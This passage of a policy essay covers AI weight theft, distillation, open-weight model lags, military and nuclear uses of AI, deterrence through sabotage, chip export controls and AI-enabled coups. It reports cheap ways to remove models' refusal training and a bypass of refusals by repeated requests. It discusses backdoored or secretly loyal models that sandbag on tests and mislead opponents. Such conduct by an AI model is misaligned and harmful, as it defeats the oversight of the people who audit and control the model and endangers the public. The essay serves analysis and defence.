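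### What the thief gets

A stolen copy comes without the developer's filters and monitoring, and the thief can train it to stop refusing requests. A developer that catches a criminal using its model can close their account, but it can't recall a stolen copy.

A thief would first need chips to run the model. A server with eight current Nvidia chips has enough memory for a compressed 500-gigabyte copy. The table shows roughly how many skilled workers the model could match on different amounts of hardware, for long tasks on which it uses 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person.

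| Thief's hardware | Chips | Human-equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|
| One server | 8 | 4 to 40 |
| One rack | 72 | 40 to 400 |
| A large data centre | 100,000 | 50,000 to 500,000 |

These figures are at least as uncertain as the estimate for Colossus 2, and a small server would run a large model less efficiently than a full data centre. The differences in scale matter more than the exact numbers. Forty tireless experts without safeguards would greatly help a group planning a biological attack or a series of break-ins, but would do almost nothing for a country's economy or army. To use a stolen model as its owner does, a thief needs a large supply of chips, and very few organisations besides states and big technology companies have one.

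Buying and running chips also leaves evidence. A rack of them costs a few million dollars and draws about 120 kilowatts, as much as dozens of homes, so it needs an industrial site. A thief could rent one from a cloud company instead, but the company might ask who the customer is or notice what they are running. The thief would also need engineers to write or adapt the software that spreads the model over many chips, though this is probably a smaller problem every year, since the stolen model is itself good at programming.

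### How a stolen copy ages

Slowing the theft of a model's weights reduces their value to the thief, even if nobody notices the theft. The stolen weights stay the same while the owner's models and open-weight models keep improving. If open-weight models trail the frontier by eight months, and the thief takes two months to copy the weights and get them running, the thief has six months before an equally good model is free to download. If a limit on outgoing data stretches the copying alone to 185 days, less than two months are left.

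How long a stolen model stays useful depends on what the thief wants it for. A hacker's copy becomes less useful quickly, because defenders with newer models will find and repair many of the flaws it could have exploited. A terrorist's copy would stay useful for longer. The biology of a dangerous virus stays the same, so a model good enough to guide an amateur in 2027 would still be good enough in 2030. Only defences outside the model, such as screening DNA orders, could make it less useful. A state with enough chips could keep its copy from becoming outdated by training it further, or use it for AI research to build a better model.

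One good objection to spending heavily on all this security, which Multipliercg raises, is that most known frontier models from China are open-weight, with no protection at all. If anyone can download an equal model within a year, SL5 protects only a lead of several months, while slowing research considerably. Thiergart replies that secure data centres would be needed even if China had caught up, because two evenly matched rivals would have strong reasons to sabotage each other. An intruder who can reach the weights may be able to damage them or interfere with training, and when AI is speeding up its own development, a delay of weeks might decide who stays ahead.

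The objection also assumes that someone will publish an equivalent model. That is reasonable for a model already on public sale, and it makes SL5 seem hard to justify for most of today's products. The assumption is much less reliable for models that developers withhold. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were each keeping secret the weaknesses that their unreleased models had found in current cryptography. A spy who copied one of those models might be able to make it find the same weaknesses, and could use them to read old encrypted messages for years without anyone knowing.

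## Can a rival get the same abilities without stealing the weights?

A rival can catch up with a leading developer without stealing its model weights. It can train its own model on the answers the leader's model gives, learn the leader's research methods, or wait for someone to publish a model that is just as good.

### Copying the answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Before a language model writes each token, it gives every possible token a probability. In the method that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student sees all of these probabilities, and training adjusts its weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

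*loss = −Σ p(token) × log q(token)*

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match.

A company that sells access to its model usually returns only text. The student is then trained on just the token the teacher picked, with a loss of −log q(that token). Over many samples this averages to the same quantity, but each sample contains much less information. If the teacher gives a word a 10% chance, the full probabilities include that figure directly, while estimating it to within two percentage points from text alone would take about 225 samples.

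Developers also hide most of the reasoning their models write before answering, because it is excellent training material. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to get around this restriction by asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. A teacher model can also create practice tasks for the student model and grade its work.

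Some abilities transfer poorly to models that learn from another model's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with models that learned from its outputs and are smaller, meaning they use fewer weights for each token.

| Model | Size | Competition mathematics | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
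| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Each science question has four answer options, so the smallest student model did only a little better than guessing. Distilled models also tend to be worse at recalling facts, and they may do better on benchmarks than in general use.

Distillation also can't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked. The student has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the computing power. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, adds that some teachers' outputs make a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

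### The accusations against Chinese companies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it doesn't sell in China. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

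The US government made a broader accusation in a joint advisory in September. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that the six have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly spread requests over many services, shared premium subscriptions among developers and bought access through resellers that disguise their customers. The agencies call distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy.

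The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. That can't be right, because Epoch AI dates GPT-5 to August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 to September. The agencies may have given the wrong period, since DeepSeek released new versions of V3 until December. But neither American model can have contributed to the original R1, which made DeepSeek famous when it came out in January 2025.

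DeepSeek has denied the narrower charge that R1 learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. Its researchers told this to reviewers of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. They acknowledged that R1's training data came from the web and so could include text written by other models. Their reply came before both 2026 accusations and doesn't address Claude.

### How much does distillation explain?

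Lambert thinks Anthropic's concern is fair but doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese companies' progress. He estimates that the MiniMax and Moonshot exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, they would cost only $1.5 million to $4 million.

He calls DeepSeek's share negligible, which may be too strong. If each exchange had 25,000 tokens, the top of his range, 150,000 exchanges would contain 3.75 billion tokens, and Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. But DeepSeek used some of its exchanges for grading and for rewriting answers on politically sensitive subjects, and these were probably much shorter.

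Epoch AI estimates that distillation can reduce the computing power needed for a broadly capable model several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, so distillation probably can't close the whole gap. This evidence is patchy, but it fits Anthropic's claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on distillation better than it fits the agencies' stronger word, "core".

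Stopping distillation would be difficult. Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar requests from coordinated accounts, but resellers replace the accounts it closes, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, but this could also give honest customers worse answers without their knowing. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* proposes export restrictions on the companies responsible, followed by financial sanctions if they continue. It also acknowledges the charge of hypocrisy, since American developers trained their own models on text scraped from the internet. Lambert thinks limits on chip sales would do far more than limits on distillation.

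### Learning the methods

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It reports that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer whose methods were two years out of date would need about eight times as much computing power to match one with current methods.

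These insights are harder to guard than weights because they are small and exist in many places. With transfers limited to 1 megabit a second, stealing a weights file would take 185 days, but copying a one-page description of a new training method would take about a fortieth of a second. An employee who remembers the method can pass it on without using the network. Insights also appear in code, internal documents, chat messages and conference talks.

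The RAND team identified 44 ways for insights to leak. The people it consulted rated human spying and the exploitation of weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, even the least capable. The main defence is to divide up information so that few people know the whole method. At the highest levels of protection, a company would also need shielded buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on where its researchers travel and whom they talk to. Guarding the model weights restricts daily work much less, because most researchers never need to copy them.

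Many leaks are legal. Researchers change employers and take what they know with them, and California, where several leading developers are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that forbid joining a competitor. Just knowing that something works can also help rivals. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, some with several times less computing power.

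A rough calculation shows how much these routes might be worth. Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's computing power. Suppose also that the leader's computing power grows fourfold a year and better methods make it go three times as far, for a twelvefold combined gain. Then:

*months behind = 12 × log(gap) ÷ log(12)*

The gap is how many times more computing power the rival would need to match the leader. Distillation might cut the gap to a third of its size, while using methods that are eight months old would double it.

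| | Current methods | Methods eight months old |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 11 months | 14 months |
| With distillation | 6 months | 9 months |

In this example, distillation saves about five months and up-to-date methods save about three. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, which is within the table's range. Smuggled or rented chips would also narrow the gap, so this doesn't prove that distillation is the reason.

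### Waiting for publication

Someone without a research team can download an open-weight model. On December 3, 2026, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* measured how long open-weight models had taken to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. In May, Epoch AI had put the average lag on its capabilities index at four months.

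Open models are probably further behind than general benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably more accurate, because developers can tune a model, even by accident, to questions they have seen.

The UK's AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of earlier closed models. Its report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 did better on short tasks than on long simulated attacks, which are closer to real intrusions. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar lag for GLM-5.3,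 the successor to GLM-5.2.

A model that trails the frontier can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. In biology, Zhang cites OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model from August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, OpenAI's closed model from April 2025.

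### Safeguards on a downloaded model

Training a downloaded model to stop refusing requests is cheap. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish spent less than $200 training the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 this way, and it then refused fewer than 1% of the harmful requests in their tests. A year later, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in 13 open-weight models depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity. They could remove that pattern by editing the weights, with little effect on the models' other abilities.

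Some models have weak safeguards to begin with. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the request a few times. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks and block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. However, CAISI also found signs that GLM-5.2 resists jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can even weaken safeguards by accident while adapting a model for harmless work.

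A more durable approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text relevant to biological weapons, and the resulting models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training. But a model could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. Filtering is less promising against hacking, because finding a flaw takes much the same knowledge as writing good software.

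If a developer discovers a dangerous ability after publishing a model's weights, it can release a safer version, but it can't delete the copies that people already have. Licences that forbid misuse are hard to enforce. A developer that keeps its weights private can add a filter overnight or withdraw the model.

Developers often defend publishing a model's weights by arguing that the marginal risk is small, meaning that the model adds little to the harm people can already do with existing ones. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, other open-weight models did about as well on the laboratory questions, so publishing it seemed to add little risk. This is a fair test of a single release, but if each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass while the total risk keeps growing.

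Publishing weights also helps defenders. Hugging Face turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 during the July break-in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The US government has so far let developers decide whether to publish weights. It debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

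### How long a lead lasts

A developer may have a dangerous ability to itself for only a few weeks. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index about a week after Fable's release, and Anthropic and OpenAI each independently found weaknesses in current cryptography. An open-weight model with similar abilities usually follows three to ten months after a closed model goes on sale. Models that people can run at home take longer to catch up. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip trailed the best models by up to a year.

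These lags are measured from public release. If a developer keeps a model to itself for four months before selling it, an open-weight equivalent might arrive 7 to 14 months after the developer first had the model. Rivals can't distil a model they can't query, so withholding it removes one of the main ways to catch up and makes theft more attractive.

Strict security can slow a developer's own research, so the delay has to be weighed against the lead that a theft would erase. Suppose it slows research by 10%, or 1.2 months a year, and a theft would erase a six-month lead. Considering the lead alone, the security would be worthwhile only if it cut the yearly chance of theft by more than 1.2 ÷ 6, or 20 percentage points. For a withheld model with a twelve-month lead, the threshold would be 10 points. It would be lower still after counting the harm a thief could do by using the model without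 safeguards, or the flaws defenders could fix in the extra months.

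## What could a government do to other states with such a model?

If a government had a Nobel-level model before its rivals did, it could use the model to design weapons, read their messages and break into their networks. Amodei fears that countries without a comparable model could hardly defend themselves, because they would be "outsmarted at every turn". But other developers have usually caught up with a new model within a year. In that time, the model could speed up almost anything the government does on a computer, but it would have much less effect on how fast factories run.

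### What a model adds to military power

Most drones in the war in Ukraine need a human pilot, and usually a radio link that the enemy can jam. A fully autonomous drone would find and attack targets without either. Amodei imagines millions or billions of them, each run by its own AI, with a stronger model coordinating the swarm. A Nobel-level model could improve the drones' design and write their software. But a 500-gigabyte model won't run on a cheap drone's chip, so the drones would carry much weaker models. Manufacturing capacity would also limit the size of a swarm. Ukraine made about 2 million drones in 2024, and at that rate a billion would take 500 years. China makes most of the world's small civilian drones, so the country with the best model might not have the biggest swarm.

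Intelligence agencies could benefit sooner, because they collect far more than their staff can read. Suppose an agency intercepts 100 million messages a day, each about 100 tokens long. If an analyst can read 1,000 a day, the agency would need 100,000 analysts to read them all. At $1 per million tokens, a model could read them for $10,000 a day. The agency would still need satellites, antennas and spies to collect the messages, and rivals could plant false ones.

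Cyberattacks depend less on factories than the other ways a state could use such a model against its rivals. Amodei doubts that defenders could keep up if one country's model were far ahead. But the damage may not last, as in 2015, when a cyberattack in Ukraine caused only a short blackout. A state would therefore probably gain most from hacking an enemy just before a larger attack.

Weapons research falls in between. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, predicts that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s. He cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48% of their money on research and development, 21 to 22% on administration and sales, and 31 to 51% on production. If AI removed 90% of the research and administration costs and half of the production costs, total costs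 would fall to between 22 and 30% of today's level, a three- to fivefold saving. A tenfold saving would require much deeper cuts in the cost of materials, welding and assembly. New missiles would also still need test flights, even if a model planned them.

A government could use such a model for strategic advice without building any factories. Amodei describes a "virtual Bismarck", named after the statesman who unified Germany, that could plan a country's diplomacy and wars. But it is hard to train a model for this work, because nobody can fight the same war twice to find out whether the advice was good.

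### What armed forces use today

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Wall Street Journal reported that the US military used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but Claude's exact role isn't public. Other known uses are more routine. New Pentagon rules for developing software with AI took effect in September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). In October the department announced a trial of AI for managing classified information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

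The United States is also reorganising its forces. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring military drone operations together, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops* (Vincent, 2026). Peniston (2026) writes in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* that it will be the 12th combatant command, the type of headquarters that directs US military operations.

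President Trump had announced something vaguer on September 19. "I am forming the AI Force," he wrote, comparing it to the Space Force, the military branch he founded in his first term. *Trump Announces New “AI Force”* (Klippenstein, 2026) discusses it as a possible seventh branch of the military. But according to *Trump floats ‘AI Force’ to boost industry* (Graham, 2026), Trump's post also promised to help AI grow while "looking for BAD", which sounds more like a regulator's job. *Trump wants an ‘AI Force.’ What would that actually look like?* (Graham, 2026) notes that he gave few details about its mission, powers or place in government. A new military branch needs an act of Congress, and the Space Force was created 18 months after Trump ordered it.

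Less is public about China. A February 2026 analysis by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, cited by the Pentagon's Irregular Warfare Center, found that China was using AI to manage warships, assessing threats with language models, and building autonomous systems for surveillance and attack. The center's complaint that China won't define limits for these systems is not entirely fair, because China is one of seven nuclear-armed states that have said humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

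More than a decade of UN talks on autonomous weapons had not produced a treaty by early 2026. The talks in Geneva work by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations; Russia voted against. At a separate summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of 85 countries signed a non-binding declaration on military AI, but the United States and China did not, Reuters reported. Compliance with a ban would be hard to check, and inspectors could learn little by counting drones, because the same drone can run software that waits for a person's approval or software that doesn't.

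### Could a short lead become decisive?

American models have been about seven months ahead of Chinese ones on average since 2023. That is too short a time to build a new army, but the lead could still be decisive, according to one argument, because each model helps to build the next. If a new generation of models takes a year to develop, a seven-month lead is worth about half a generation. If models speed up the research so that a generation takes three months, the same lead is worth more than two generations, and the rival faces a much stronger opponent.

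Amodei worries that the leader's advantage could then keep growing until nobody could catch up. But chip supply may limit research however capable the models are, and Google DeepMind measured no clear speed-up in October 2026. Rivals can also steal or distil the leader's models. The leader would still have to turn its advantage into military power before losing it, and Pimpale expects the satellites and missile defences he has in mind not to be ready until the mid-2030s. A seven-month lead would therefore have to grow to several years, unless the government could win mainly by hacking.

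### Would nuclear weapons still deter an attack?

Nuclear weapons let weaker countries resist stronger ones. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Russia can resist American pressure on anything it cares enough about by raising the risk of nuclear war. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, use this example in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. They explain that deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force.

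Amodei suggests that AI might defeat the nuclear deterrent by finding and striking nuclear submarines, manipulating the people who operate the weapons, or hacking the satellites that detect launches.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. The ocean covers a vast area, seawater blocks radar, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. An attacker also has to destroy all of them at nearly the same moment:

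*chance of destroying every submarine = (chance of destroying each one)^(number at sea)*

If ten submarines are at sea and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, it has a 60% chance of destroying all ten. Even at 99% each, there is about a 10% chance that at least one survives, and one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. These figures assume that each submarine's survival is independent of the others'. That assumption would fail if a new sensor revealed all of them at once, though a good countermeasure might then hide them all again.

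Pimpale thinks that large numbers of radar satellites could spot the wakes of moving submarines, that laser satellites could find even stationary ones in clear weather, and that underwater drones could then follow them. Winter-Levy replies that drones have limited range and endurance, and that defenders can jam sensors or play recordings of submarines as decoys. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) treat hiding versus finding as one of four military contests that AI could reshape, and AI can help both sides. The US Navy was already fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because they had to pass through narrow stretches of sea.

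To manipulate the people who operate another state's nuclear weapons, a government would have to reach many carefully vetted people at once. American missile crews work in pairs, so one compromised officer can't launch or block a launch alone. Submarine crews have little contact with the outside world on patrol, and British prime ministers leave sealed orders for submarine commanders in case an attack destroys the government.

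Hacking the warning satellites could stop a country from launching its missiles before the attacker's warheads arrive. It would not disarm submarines, which can retaliate days later. Ground radars would still work, and a sudden loss of satellites during a crisis would look like the start of an attack. According to Lawfare, nobody can hack American nuclear weapons directly because they aren't on a network, but the systems that transmit launch orders are a possible weak point.

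An attacker might also try to shoot down any missiles that survived. In Pimpale's illustrative example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side buying interceptors goes bankrupt first. He argues that this reverses if AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000. That would be a hundredfold fall, but he forecasts a tenfold one, which would make the two weapons equally expensive.

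These obstacles make a disarming strike look very unlikely in the next few years. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very rapid jump in AI could change this, because defenders would have no time to respond. Lalwani also doubts that a president would trust an AI system to locate every Chinese nuclear weapon. But fear of such a strike could do harm long before the technology works. Pimpale expects countries that doubt their deterrent to build more weapons and prepare to launch them sooner, which would make an accidental war more likely.

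Amodei also warns that nuclear deterrence could fail without any technical breakthrough. A country might not use nuclear weapons against a drone swarm, and it might not notice a clear moment to respond if its rival relied on surveillance and propaganda. Russia did not use nuclear weapons when Ukrainian troops invaded its Kursk region in August 2024, which supports his point. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and most of the others have no nuclear-armed ally to protect them.

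### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

If leaders ask a model for advice in a crisis, it matters how readily the model escalates. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and an accident sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one.

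At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose to make concessions or withdraw. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action and an accident escalated it. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every game against other models. With a deadline, it escalated much further and won 75% of the time.

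The game's rules probably explain part of this. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. This gave leaders in the game a good reason to escalate, whereas real leaders also have a population to lose. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few to support all of his findings with statistical confidence.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much more restraint. The researchers gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the crisis scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and a strike in less than 2%. Each answer was a single decision, with no score to win and no opponent to provoke the model.

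The models' answers were unstable, though. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases and mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers in 24%. An official who asks only once could therefore get a nuclear recommendation that the model would not repeat if asked again. On average, models gave nuclear answers 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, a difference that may partly reflect the countries' real policies. The study has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether models are more aggressive than human advisers.

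### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a different kind of deterrence in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that no major power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every field. It would instead sabotage the rival's project, starting with spying and covert interference and escalating to cyberattacks or, in the end, missile strikes on data centres. Expecting this should deter each side from trying to race ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on stopping a project early.

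To do this, a government has to know how far its rival has got. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that counting chips and data centres isn't enough, because a better algorithm could produce a breakthrough that nobody outside sees. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. False alarms are just as dangerous. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that spies would raise the alarm in 80% of such cases but also in 10% of harmless ones. Then the chance that an alarm is right is:

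*(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 30%*

A government that acted on every alarm would attack a harmless project 70% of the time.

Critics also say that it isn't clear what should trigger an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that a nuclear strike is unmistakable, while AI progress has no equally clear threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, propose using the point at which a large fleet of AI systems develops the next generation without human involvement. They add that vague threats can also deter, since nobody has tested how large a cyberattack on US infrastructure would have to be to bring a nuclear response. But automation happens gradually, and a foreign spy would struggle to tell whether humans still contributed to 20% of a developer's code changes or to none.

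The largest worry is that sabotage would start a war. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a country that gives up its project loses as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race itself, and that agreed steps and inspections would reduce it. Their comparison of MAIM to US action against Iran's nuclear programme is weak, because China has nuclear weapons to retaliate with and Iran had none. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that MAIM would become dangerously unstable if developers protected their projects so well that only missile strikes could stop them.

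Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, but that doesn't make open threats the best policy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons, so that it could survive a rival's breakthrough. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint and reassurance. Neither approach requires a government to judge correctly, and in time, how close its rival is to a breakthrough.

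### Should the United States sell China chips?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though in December 2025 Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 there in return for 25% of the revenue. Amodei calls blocking sales of chips and chip-making equipment perhaps the most important single step against AI-powered dictatorship. He says China is several years behind in mass-producing frontier chips, and that Nobel-level models may arrive during those years. Democracies could use the extra time to develop AI more carefully.

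In the earlier distillation example, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power was about eleven months behind, while one with a third would be about five months behind. By this rough calculation, cutting the rival's share from a third to a tenth would gain the leader about six months. It would also cut the number of copies the rival could run by 70%, which might matter more for hacking or reading intercepted messages.

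Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has an obvious interest in selling more chips, has called the controls a failure and argues that they pushed Chinese companies to develop their own. Supporters of sales also say that the United States gains influence when other countries build on its technology. Amodei answers that China is determined to make its own chips regardless, so selling to it only helps it in the meantime. He concedes that controls can't delay China for more than a few years, and smuggling and rented foreign data centres shorten the delay.

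The case for controls is stronger if Nobel-level models are close, because a delay of months or a few years would then cover the most dangerous period. But controls could raise the risk of conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme might choose war if it lost hope of stealing its rivals' best models or disrupting their work.

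## Could a government, or a few people, use such a model to seize power at home?

Export controls may keep a model away from a foreign government, but they don't protect people from their own. The main protection at home is that rulers need other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. The head of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and drag the legislators out. The commander didn't do so, and 190 legislators voted to end martial law, which lasted about six hours. By contrast, Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, had the army's support when he dissolved Congress in April 1992, and he stayed in power for eight more years.

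A plan that depends on many people can fail at each of them:

*chance that everyone obeys = (chance that each commander obeys)^(number of commanders)*

If a plot needs 20 commanders, and each has an independent 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all of them obey is only 12%. If copies of one AI model ran all 20 units instead, and the model also had a 90% chance of obeying, the copies would probably all respond the same way. The chance that all 20 units obey would then be about 90%.

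### Loyal machines

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could make a coup possible even in an established democracy. They consider AI that surpasses top experts in weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. This goes beyond a Nobel-level model, which doesn't have to be able to control robots. They name three risk factors: AI that is loyal only to a leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful models.

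AI systems could end up loyal only to a leader even if nobody planned a coup. A president is often the formal head of the armed forces, and so has a legitimate reason to want military systems to obey presidential orders. Designers might train the systems to follow both the law and the president without deciding which takes priority when they conflict. If war seemed likely, the armed forces might deploy the systems anyway. The same could happen in government offices if AI systems replaced officials, who can now delay an improper order, refuse it or tell a journalist.

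A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately built into a model, to serve a particular person or group. The model would work normally until it had a chance to help them. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the heads of AI companies, who control how their models are trained. At present a chief executive would need help from engineers, who might object. If AI systems did the research, the executive could order them to build the loyalty into the next model. That model could then pass it on to its successors, including those that later run military equipment.

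Researchers have shown that simple versions of a hidden loyalty are possible. In 2024 a team led by Anthropic trained models to behave well until a particular cue appeared in the prompt, and standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic asked four teams to investigate a model with a concealed aim. The three teams that could study its weights and training data found the aim, while the team that could only talk to the model did not. This is encouraging for auditors with full access, but a plotter whose model was much better than the auditors' could hide a loyalty more carefully.

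Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most powerful models. This already happens in a mild form. Only people inside Anthropic and OpenAI could use the unreleased models that found weaknesses in current cryptography, though the two companies are rivals and both told the government. Access would narrow further if AI replaced the researchers who now use these models every day. An executive or a head of state could then have millions of expert AI advisers while everyone else had a weaker model.

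Each factor makes the others worse. Someone with exclusive access to the best model can use it to hide a model's secret loyalties from auditors. A secretly loyal model can also give its master's opponents bad advice, or deliberately do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate it.

### Routes to a coup

Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to take over by using military AI, and a fifth that works without it.

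| Route | What it requires | Main defence they propose |
|---|---|---|
| A leader orders military machines to take over | Widely deployed autonomous forces that put the leader above the law | Split command so that nobody controls enough of them |
| Military machines obey a secret master | Widely deployed autonomous forces and a corrupted developer | Audits, and systems from several independent developers |
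| A plotter hacks the machines | Widely deployed autonomous forces and a large lead in hacking | Use the best models to secure military systems first |
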